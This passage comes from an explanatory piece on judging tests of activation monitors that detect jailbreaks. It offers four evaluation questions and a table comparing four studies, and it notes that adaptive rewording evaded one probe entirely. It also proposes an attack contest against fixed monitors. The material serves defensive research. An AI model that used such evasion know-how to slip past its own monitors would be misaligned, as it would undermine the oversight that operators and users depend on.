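A detector can score worse on new data because the data differ from its training data, which is called mismatch, or because they are harder to classify. Mallet and colleagues separate these explanations by training another detector on the new source and testing it there. Suppose a detector trained on source A has an error of 0.30 on source B. If a detector trained on B has an error of 0.28, mismatch accounts for only 0.02 of the first detector's error, but if it has an error of 0.10, mismatch accounts for 0.20. Researchers could report the same comparison for jailbreak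 detectors.

### Judging a published monitor

A reader can ask four things about the test of an activation monitor:

1. Did it include whole families of attacks that were absent from training and from the choice of settings? New examples of a familiar attack are not enough.
2. Did it measure false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs, including ones that share an attack's topic or format?
3. Does it report the share of attacks caught at a low false-alarm rate, with the threshold set before the test?
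4. Did someone who knew the detector try to evade it, while still getting a useful harmful answer?

The table applies these questions to four studies with relatively thorough tests.

| Study | New attack families | Unfamiliar harmless inputs | Low false-alarm rate | Tester who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Yes, six methods | Average scores only | Attacks caught at 1%, for a threshold set on harmless inputs from the test's source | No |
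| Azov and colleagues | Partly, since some text attacks came from a familiar source | Yes | Set to 0.1%, but up to 11% on new inputs | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues (Anthropic) | Attempts by people absent from the training data | Yes, a month of real traffic | 0.05% of queries refused, for the whole system | Partly, since testers could adapt but faced the whole system |
| Kramár and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Yes, known jailbreaks and rewritten stories | Yes, long prompts and security conversations | About 1% and 3% on these inputs | They say adapted attacks still succeed |

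None of the four shows a monitor that does well on all these counts. Anthropic's test comes closest to real use.

The answer to the last question can overturn the answers to the others. The middle-layer probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested flagged most harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the versions rewritten to evade it. Anyone reporting such a test should also state how many attempts the attacker made.

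A public contest could test several monitors on all four questions, but it would have to reverse the roles in BOSS. The organisers would publish the model and the monitors, with each threshold already fixed on harmless inputs from several sources, and the contestants would submit attacks. Judges would have to check the answers for accuracy as well as harm, since an attack that evades a monitor but produces nonsense hasn't succeeded.
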